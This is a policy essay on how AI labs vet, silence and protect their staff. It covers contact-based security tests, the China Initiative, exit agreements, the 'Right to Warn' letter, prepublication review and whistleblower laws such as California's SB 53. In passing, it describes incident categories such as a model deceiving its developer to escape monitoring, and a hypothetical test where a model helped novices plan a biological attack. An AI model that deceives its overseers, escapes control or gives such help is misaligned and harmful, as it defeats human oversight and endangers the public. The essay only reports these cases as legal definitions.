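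The main alternative is to consider what workers do and whom they deal with. The usual model is section 126.18 of the ITAR, reprinted in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*. It applies to foreign companies that receive American military technology, not to labs in the United States. The State Department adopted it in 2011, after its demands for employees' birthplaces and citizenships caused friction with allies over privacy and human rights. A foreign company may share the technology with staff from third countries if those staff have a security clearance from the host government, or if the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its nationals, business ties, a home or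 salary there, and continued allegiance to it.

Under the regulation, nationality alone does not bar access, but an employee who has substantive contacts with people from any of the eight policy-of-denial countries is presumed to pose a risk of diversion. The table compares how four hypothetical researchers would fare under the June 12 letter and under a test like this, if a lab applied it to everyone.

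| Researcher | June 12 letter | Contacts test |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian on a work visa, no ties to listed countries | Excluded | Cleared |
| Chinese citizen with a green card who visits her parents in Shanghai every year | Allowed | Presumed a risk |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa who has no remaining ties to China | Excluded | Probably cleared |
| American-born citizen with a secret salary from a Chinese company | Allowed | Presumed a risk, if the lab finds out |

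The contacts test does better on the first, third and fourth researchers. It comes close to exclusion by nationality for the second, because nearly everyone who grew up in China has relatives and old friends there. A lab that counted each of those ties as a warning sign would exclude mostly Chinese people, and would collect far more information about them than a passport check requires.

Whether the test differs in practice therefore depends on what can overcome the presumption. Under the guidelines for government clearances, an applicant can answer a concern about foreign relatives by showing that those relationships are unlikely to create a conflict of interest. A lab could go further and give most weight to a person's choices, such as concealing an outside job. Linwei Ding's undisclosed company in China was a much better warning sign than his nationality, which he shared with many honest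 colleagues.

### What happened under the China Initiative

The United States has already investigated scientists over their ties to China, under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to fight economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen, mostly over matters such as failing to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant applications. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021. His lab closed and his research group broke up, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the chief editor of the *Science* journals, found very little evidence that anyone had passed trade secrets to China. The department ended the program, at least in name, in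 February 2022.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2023:

- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 42 percent were afraid to conduct research.
- 65 percent worried about collaborating with China.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.
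- 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

These figures are probably too high. An advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest distributed the survey through Chinese-American professional associations. People who felt harmed were more likely to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both biases. The program was also not the only cause of fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent of respondents cited government investigations, but 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had risen during the pandemic. The survey also left out people working in industry.

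Records of scientists' actual moves are firmer evidence, though harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on published papers to count engineers and computer scientists of Chinese origin who moved from the United States to China. They found 22 in 2005, 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021. The program may have pushed some people out, but the number was already rising before 2018 as Chinese universities grew richer and better, so the trend alone can't show how many. Those who moved were a tiny share of all Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, and 89 percent of survey respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

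*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health into undisclosed foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with China before the investigations published less in the life sciences afterward, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said their research had suffered.

In the survey, 84 percent of respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms and disclosures. Proposals to make AI lab researchers list their foreign contacts could raise the same fear, even though such a rule looks milder than exclusion. A researcher who could lose her career over an omission may decide that it is safer to have fewer contacts or to work somewhere else.

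### A Communist in the shipyard

Eugene Robel, a machinist at a Seattle shipyard, belonged to the Communist Party. A 1950 statute made it a crime for party members to work in any plant that the Secretary of Defense had designated a defense facility. The Secretary designated the shipyard in 1962, and prosecutors charged Robel after he kept working there. He had worked there for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his membership.

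In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down the ban by six votes to two. Chief Justice Warren accepted that Congress may keep likely saboteurs out of sensitive defense jobs. But he found that this statute violated the First Amendment by establishing guilt by association alone. It punished even passive members, members who rejected the party's illegal aims, and members in nonsensitive jobs.

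A law that barred members of an AI protest group from working at frontier labs would almost certainly fail for the same reasons. *Robel* offers less protection to a worker who loses a clearance, because officials judge her individually and courts seldom question their decisions. It offers no protection to a worker whose private employer acts on its own. A lab writing its own rules could still use Warren's distinctions and consider a person's intent and what her job lets her do before considering her memberships.

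### Politics and open letters

Private-sector workers have to rely on statutes. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities or affiliations, or influencing them by threatening dismissal. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state supreme court read "political activity" to include promoting a cause as well as a party or candidate. Campaigning for a pause in AI development should qualify. The law has no general exception for companies that do sensitive work, but it does not protect leaking confidential documents to help a campaign.

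Federal labor law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers appeals to the public and to legislators. Lab staff who publish an open letter against intrusive vetting or harsh secrecy agreements would have a good claim to protection, since both are conditions of their work. If the letter argued only that a model might endanger the world, their claim would be weaker, because the danger doesn't affect them mainly as employees.

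A letter that attacks the company's product carries an added risk. In a 1953 case, television station technicians in a contract dispute handed out leaflets that criticized the station's programs but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. On that reasoning, researchers who want to warn about a model would do better to connect the warning to their own working conditions, such as pressure to skip safety tests. Supervisors have no protection in either case, which may leave out many senior researchers because they lead teams.

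### Having to report one's friends

Contact-reporting rules let a worker keep her friendships but require her to tell her employer or the government about them. Even if the rules exempted casual contacts, as those for cleared defense workers do, they would burden AI researchers more than most machinists because the field is international. A researcher in San Francisco may have close collaborators in London, Toronto and Beijing, a foreign spouse and several foreign roommates. Reporting also puts her friends in a security file without their consent.

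The Supreme Court considered a similar demand in *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960). Arkansas made teachers list every organization they had belonged to or regularly supported in the past five years. The Court agreed that a state may look into its teachers' fitness, but held, by five votes to four, that such a broad question interfered too much with freedom of association. Many of the memberships had no bearing on the job, and teachers would avoid unpopular groups if their superiors would see the list. This constitutional limit does not bind private labs, though California's privacy right might impose a similar one. A narrower rule would cover the contacts a security team can act on, by asking researchers to report anyone who seeks nonpublic information, offers them money or tries to recruit them for a foreign government.

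### When the security team tracks activists

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. A job posting for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism, crime and spying by foreign states. In a podcast recorded the year before, a security manager at the company said staff got an hour's warning that a protest's start time had changed, which let them route an executive around it. Anthropic had also told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior" over time through a "person-of-interest process."

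The article does not show that Anthropic has investigated employees for knowing activists or belonging to their groups. It draws largely on job advertisements and a promotional interview, and Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. "Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's own term for the company's methods. Steering an executive around a demonstration is ordinary corporate security, and the company has faced real threats.

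Staff may come under suspicion because of people they know if a company combines its records on protesters with its records on employees. Many people who work on AI safety came to the labs through the same meetings, online forums and friendships as people who now protest outside them. Suppose a security team keeps a file on a protest group, and a researcher's roommate helps organize the group. If the company's insider-threat software draws on that file, the researcher may get a higher risk score because of her roommate, even though she hasn't leaked anything and may disagree with the protesters.

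If the company dismissed her for this, she could sue under California's political-activity law, but she would have to argue that the law protects friendships as well as memberships. More likely, a manager would move her off a sensitive project for unspecified security reasons. She would then have trouble proving anything, because the company could withhold its security data if she asked for her records. A lab could prevent much of this by keeping its files on outside groups away from the people who assess staff, and by investigating an employee only when it has evidence of something she did, such as passing on a floor plan or an executive's schedule.

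## What may lab workers say in public?

Contracts mostly determine what an AI researcher may say in public. She usually signs one when she joins the lab and sometimes another when she leaves. Government secrecy rules add stricter limits, but so far only for the few researchers who handle classified information. The contracts drew little attention until May 2024, when journalists obtained the ones OpenAI gave to departing staff.

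### OpenAI's exit agreement

AI researchers get much of their pay as company equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. OpenAI used equity that its staff had already earned to get them to give up the right to criticize it. According to a Vox report quoted on a programming blog (Willison, 2024), an exit agreement banned former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he believed he would lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

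Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to cancel vested equity. Gizmodo noted that his signature was reportedly on some of the company documents that allowed it. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticizing the company and told them it had never canceled vested equity and never would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

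OpenAI may have kept some leverage over former staff. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology, claimed that in July 2025 the company could still forbid them to sell their equity. Someone who needs her old employer's permission to sell has a reason not to criticize it, whatever her contract says.

In July 2024, whistleblowers took another complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. They said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any reward for doing so. The commission's rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

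### Keeping a secret and keeping quiet

The exit agreement required workers to keep secrets and not to criticize the lab. A former researcher might read in a newspaper that her old lab's AI agents broke into another company, then say on the radio that the lab is careless. She would not break a nondisclosure agreement, because she revealed no secret, but she would break a non-disparagement agreement, even if everything she said was true.

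The security case for guarding AI labs justifies only a duty to keep secrets, because a foreign spy learns nothing useful from an engineer's opinion that her bosses are reckless. Non-disparagement agreements can be fair in settling a dispute, when a company and a departing manager each promise not to disparage the other. But a lab that demands one from every departing researcher is mainly protecting its reputation, and it keeps the public from hearing the opinions of people who know its work well.

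### What the labs' agreements provide in 2026

OpenAI has dropped non-disparagement clauses from its new employment contracts, according to AIWI. But when it published its revised policy on raising concerns in January, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and cited the technology's implications for national security. The policy, published in full (OpenAI, 2026), lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company, but lists media leaks among the misconduct that colleagues should report. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier lab.

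The policy's appendix for staff in the European Union explains that EU law may protect a worker who tells the media about a possible breach of that law if the people she first told took no proper action in time, if the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. The policy offers no such exception to staff in San Francisco.

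Anthropic never made employees' vested equity conditional on not criticizing the company, according to Sam McCandlish, one of its founders. But its standard severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States included non-disparagement terms. In 2024 it began removing these terms, said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and promised not to enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. The October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* extended that promise to future agreements, and the 2026 version describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. The company and a former employee could still disagree about what counts as a safety concern, for example if the employee objected to a military contract on safety grounds.

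*The Washington Post* reported in November 2026 that some Google DeepMind staff in London still have contracts that forbid them from ever criticizing Google. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left in October over the company's military work, ignored the ban and spoke to the BBC. Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google says it does not enforce the ban against former employees, and it has removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts but not from old ones. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one employee as saying that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

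Google's assurance is probably sincere, but a later manager could withdraw it more easily than the company could rewrite a signed contract. British law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. That helps a researcher who reports a danger in the way the law specifies, but not necessarily one who just thinks Google should stay out of weapons.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

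On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

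- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism.
- It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with its board, regulators and a qualified independent organization.
- It will let them raise those concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

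The first principle would end agreements like the one at OpenAI. The fourth was much more controversial, because it would sometimes excuse people who break a promise of secrecy.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called the letter a serious error. He supported public debate about AI risk and some protection for whistleblowers. But he argued that disclosing confidential information from a frontier lab can be dangerous even when the person means well, and that the signers' proposal would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. He also expected it to damage trust inside the labs, since product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they feared the discussions would be made public. He thought a right to discuss risks without using confidential material would have been enough.

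The signers had answered part of this in advance by accepting that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous process once a company has an adequate one. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, narrows the disagreement further in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by distinguishing trade secrets from confidential information. He defines trade secrets as information about how systems work that another organization could use to copy them. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. For example, a memo showing that managers skipped a safety test is confidential, but it would not help anyone build a model.

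Achiam's narrower right would keep that memo secret, and the public would have to choose between the researcher's word and the company's. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signers for accusing the company of recklessness without offering many details. If staff may never use confidential evidence, most of their warnings will be open to the same criticism.

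Achiam's objection is strongest when the document that proves a danger is also dangerous. For example, a report showing that a model can help make a pathogen might include the instructions the model gave. Another weakness of the fourth principle is that it does not specify who decides that the other routes have failed. In practice the worker would decide, and she might be wrong.

### What two departing researchers said

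Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026, shows how much departing staff can say without revealing secrets. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

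David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On October 3 he announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* and called the company's culture broken. He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures are growing as its systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he pointed to an already public breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

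Both men relied on opinion, general experience and public events. Under the exit agreement that OpenAI used until 2024, Robinson could have lost his equity for his essay, so the reforms made a real difference. But they did not free staff to publish evidence. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same autumn for what it called mishandling sensitive information, though the researchers say it punished them for being outspoken.

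### Asking the government's permission

The leading cases on prepublication review all involve former intelligence officials, but AI researchers who received intelligence in specially controlled compartments would have the same duty to submit their writing for review.

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 after 14 years and began to write about it. He had signed a secrecy agreement when he joined, and the agency went to court to enforce it. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that he had to submit his writing about intelligence to the CIA for review. The CIA could remove classified information that was not already public, but it had to answer within 30 days and could not suppress anything unclassified. When Marchetti and a co-author submitted a book, the agency demanded 339 deletions and later cut the number to 168. The publisher printed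 the book in 1974 with blank spaces where the deleted passages had been.

In 1977 Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst who had served in Saigon, published a book about the chaotic American withdrawal from Vietnam without submitting it for prepublication review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), by six votes to three and without hearing oral argument. It ordered him to hand over everything he had earned from the book and to submit his future writing for review. The majority reasoned that an author can't be trusted to judge what is harmless, and that foreign sources would stop helping the CIA if its former officers published without permission.

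After *Snepp*, an author who skips the review can lose her earnings even if the reviewers would have approved every word. Standard Form 312, which the defense engineer signed, is less strict. An AI researcher who signs only that form can publish an essay about her lab without asking anyone in government, and she risks her earnings only if the essay contains classified information.

Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence lawyer, and four other former officials challenged the review system in 2019. They argued that its standards were vague, that it lacked firm deadlines, and that reviewers favored authors who praised their agencies. One of them, Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator, had written a book on the torture of prisoners. He waited more than seven months for a review that ended in 113 deletions. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that the officials had a right to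 sue but upheld the system as a reasonable way to protect secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

A seven-month delay matters more for writing about AI than for a memoir of past wars, because a researcher who wanted to warn the public about a model before its release might get permission only after the company had replaced it.

### Can the government punish an opinion?

The Constitution gives government employees more protection when they speak about public affairs without revealing secrets. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for an Illinois teacher who was fired for writing to a newspaper about how the school board raised and spent money. Courts now weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern against the government's interest in running an effective workplace. In 1996, the Court extended this protection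 to independent contractors whom the government drops for their speech.

A rule that restricts many employees' speech in advance is harder to justify than punishing one employee for speaking. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court considered a law that barred federal employees from accepting money for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. It applied to, among others, a mail handler who lectured on the Quaker religion and a microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. The Court held that the government had to show real harm, serious enough to outweigh the interests of all the affected employees and their audiences, and that it had not done so for the lower- and middle-ranking employees who sued.

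These rulings leave a large gap, because the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. The Court held this by five votes to four in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, had told his supervisors in a memo that a police affidavit contained serious misstatements, and he said they retaliated. A government scientist who tests AI models therefore has no constitutional protection for an internal memo calling a model too dangerous to release. She would have a better claim if she made the same point in a newspaper as a citizen, without revealing secrets.

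These cases protect workers at private labs only when the government is behind the punishment. If an official threatened to cancel a lab's contracts unless it fired a researcher over an essay, the researcher would have a serious First Amendment claim. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike.

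A federal law that required everyone at a frontier lab to submit their writing for approval would bring *Snepp* into conflict with the 1995 ruling. The government would argue that review is a reasonable way to protect secrets. The staff could reply that most of them have never seen a classified document, and that the law would silence thousands of people to guard against a few. They would probably have the better argument as long as most of the lab's work remained unclassified. A lab that adopted the same rule voluntarily, as envisaged under RAND's fourth security level, would face no constitutional test.

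### What the government may not classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. They also may not classify information to prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that needs no protection. Basic scientific research must stay unclassified unless it is clearly related to national security. If an agency's AI system failed a safety test, the order would forbid officials to classify the result merely to spare the agency or its supplier criticism.

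The ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment depends on officials' motives, which outsiders can rarely prove. A report on a failed test may embarrass the agency and also reveal a weakness that an enemy could exploit, and an official can truthfully cite the weakness as the reason for classifying it. The order lets people with authorized access challenge a classification within the government and appeal to an interagency panel, and it forbids retribution against them. But they must keep the information secret in the meantime, and a worker may not publish it even if it was classified for a bad reason.

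### Could the government classify a lab's own research?

The classification order does not normally cover research that a lab pays for itself, so supporters of secrecy for AI sometimes point to the exception for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified. The government reads the Act to mean that even a private inventor's idea of this kind is secret from the moment she thinks of it.

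The courts have barely tested that reading. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

The act already affects AI labs in one way. If a model produced real design data for a nuclear weapon during a test, the government could treat the answer as restricted data even though no scientist wrote it. For other inventions, a 1951 law lets the government order an applicant to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. A lab can avoid such an order by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

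Congress could pass a restricted-data law for AI, but it would have trouble defining what the law covers. Weapons designers can say fairly precisely what information is part of a bomb's design. A technique for training AI, however, might improve both a homework tutor and a cyberweapon, and researchers at universities or in other countries may discover it independently. A definition broad enough to include the next important insight would also cover much of ordinary computer science. The law would also face the First Amendment challenge that *The Progressive*'s case left undecided.

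### Four statements

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco leaves a frontier lab and wants to publish one of four statements. She has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and she also signed Standard Form 312 because she once helped on a Pentagon project.

| Statement | Her contract with the lab | Government secrecy | Likely effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lab is reckless." | Allows it, unless she also signed a non-disparagement agreement | Adds no limit | Informs the public and gives rivals and attackers nothing |
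| An unpublished result showing that a model helped novices plan a biological attack | Forbids it, with narrow exceptions | Applies if, for example, an agency commissioned the test and classified the result | Warns the public, but may show attackers which model to use |
| A technique that cuts the cost of training by a third | Forbids it; the lab could also sue over a trade secret | Applies if the lab developed it under a classified contract | Helps competitors, including foreign ones |
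| A flaw that lets outsiders reach the model weights | Forbids it | Applies if the flaw affects a classified system | Helps thieves until the lab fixes it |

The opinion is the safest to publish, although she could still face a defamation suit if she supported it with false factual claims. If she still worked at the lab, it could probably fire her for the same statement unless a labor or political-activity law protected her. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon shows that a lab may tolerate such statements, but it does not give other employees a right to make them.

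There are both legal and security reasons to keep the training technique secret. Publishing it would give away the lab's investment and could speed up a rival state's program. The public rarely needs to know the method to understand a danger, so a researcher who believes the technique makes models unsafe can usually say so without explaining how it works.

The evaluation result is the hardest of the four. The public has a strong interest in knowing it, but the contract protects it as firmly as the training technique. Whether government secrecy also applies may depend on who paid for the test. Publishing only the finding, without the model's answers, would remove most of the danger but would still break her agreement. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement because silence would harm the public, but she would find that out only after the lab sued her. A confidential report to a regulator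 carries much less legal risk, but it does not inform the public.

When a lab worker wants to disclose a flaw in her lab's defenses, timing matters most. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell the owner first and publish the details after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days. She could follow the same order, but her contract would still forbid publishing the details. She could more safely say that the lab had ignored repeated warnings about its security, without describing the weakness. The people who told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository went a little further, giving the public a concrete reason to worry but also giving any would-be thief on the staff a hint about where to look.

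## Where can a worker bound by secrecy report a danger?

A worker is usually safer reporting a danger confidentially to an official than publishing it, but American law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. A researcher who believes her lab is building something dangerous but legal has fewer places to report it. If her evidence is classified, the laws written for AI staff hardly help her, and she has to use a separate reporting system inside the government.

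Five laws do most of the work for AI staff whose secrets are not classified.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Covered employees" of frontier developers | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | Court order against the retaliation; legal fees |
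| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | A violation of law | Government agencies, managers | Lawsuit; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
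| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone who discloses a trade secret | A suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret liability, but no protection against dismissal |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants, former staff | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, public authorities, sometimes the public | National courts can undo retaliation |

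### California's two laws

Unlike California's general statute, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets some AI workers report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. This right is limited to covered employees, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety ..." (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

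Nobody knows yet how many people that definition covers. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a court could read it to include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophes. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. A researcher outside the safety team has to guess how a judge will read the definition before she makes her report.

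She also has to estimate the size of the disaster. The danger must come from a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. Few engineers could say whether a flaw they have found threatens more than 50 people. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack, however large, does not count if a human directs the model to carry it out.

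The general statute, section 1102.5, covers every employee but only protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 made it much more useful by imposing new legal duties on labs. A lab may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and a lab with more than $500 million in annual revenue must follow the safety framework it publishes. An accountant who learns that her lab has broken one of these rules can report it to the attorney general, even though SB 53's own whistleblower clause does not cover her. For most staff, the new duties probably matter more than that clause.

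Neither law covers independent contractors, and LawAI notes that labs often use contractors to test models for dangerous abilities. Section 1102.5 also does not stop employers from acting against staff who breach trade-secret confidentiality, so a worker who hands over technical documents takes a greater risk than one who describes what she saw.

Large labs must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The lab must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director the report accuses. LawAI found that a worker may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause," a higher standard. If her name leaks, she could lose her job for a good-faith report that doesn't meet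 that standard.

Retaliation is hard to prove because companies can usually offer another reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 helps by shifting the burden of proof to the lab once a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

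A lab can be fined up to $1 million per violation for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but at most $10,000 for punishing the employee who reported it. A lawsuit could cost the lab more, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long disputes over which damages a worker can recover under SB 53.

### New York's older law does more than its new one

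New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but takes effect only on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. The state will also set up a way for the public to report incidents. None of the ten section headings in the bill text published by the New York State Senate concerns whistleblowers.

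Staff in New York can rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead. It used to protect workers only if they reported an actual violation that also endangered the public. Since lawmakers expanded it, a worker needs only a reasonable belief that there is a violation or a danger to the public, according to CNYBJ, a business journal in central New York. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that the law now also covers former employees and independent contractors. Workers must try to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

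An engineer in a lab's Manhattan office is protected if she reports a danger that threatens twenty people, while her colleague in San Francisco cannot be sure of protection unless the danger is catastrophic and her job title qualifies. The New York law, which is not specific to AI, protects more reports because it does not list the dangers in advance.

### Handing over a trade secret

Many workers believe their nondisclosure agreements forbid them to talk to the government. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey response from an AI employee who had not known of any government reporting channel and thought using one would have breached the agreements.

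The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 removes part of that risk. A worker is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. A researcher may well find a notice of this immunity in her confidentiality agreement, because an employer that omits it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from her in a federal trade-secret suit.

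The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press or excuse opening files without permission. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so its text would not cover a researcher who gives an official a training method because she thinks it is dangerous but lawful.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the conflict between whistleblowing and trade secrets is smaller than companies suggest. A lab's testing method might be a trade secret, but its finding that a model is dangerous may not be. Even when an official needs the secret itself, disclosing it confidentially does not give it to a competitor.

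### Europe and Britain

Since August 2, 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, runs an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive protects a wider group than either California law, including a worker's relatives and colleagues if they might suffer retaliation through their own jobs. This could matter in a field where couples often work at the same few companies. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer must prove that it had other grounds for its actions.

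The directive also comes closer to covering dangers that break no law. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating it. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to public health and safety, so a lab that knows of such a risk and does nothing may be breaking EU law, even though the same inaction might be legal in California. But the directive takes effect through member states' laws, and a researcher in San Francisco would struggle to get an American court to apply them.

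Britain has left the EU and relies on its own Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The act protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that her report is in the public interest, even if no one has broken a law. She may tell her employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. She may tell others only under stricter conditions, which usually include not acting for personal gain. If her employer dismisses her for the report, a tribunal can award uncapped compensation. An engineer in London who reports a danger in unclassified work is therefore better protected than most of her American colleagues.

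### The federal bill

No federal statute specifically protects AI workers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who make either of two kinds of report. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability," a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. OpenAI staff complained for years that too many people could open the company's code, and those complaints would have fit this category. The second concerns an "AI violation," which is either a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

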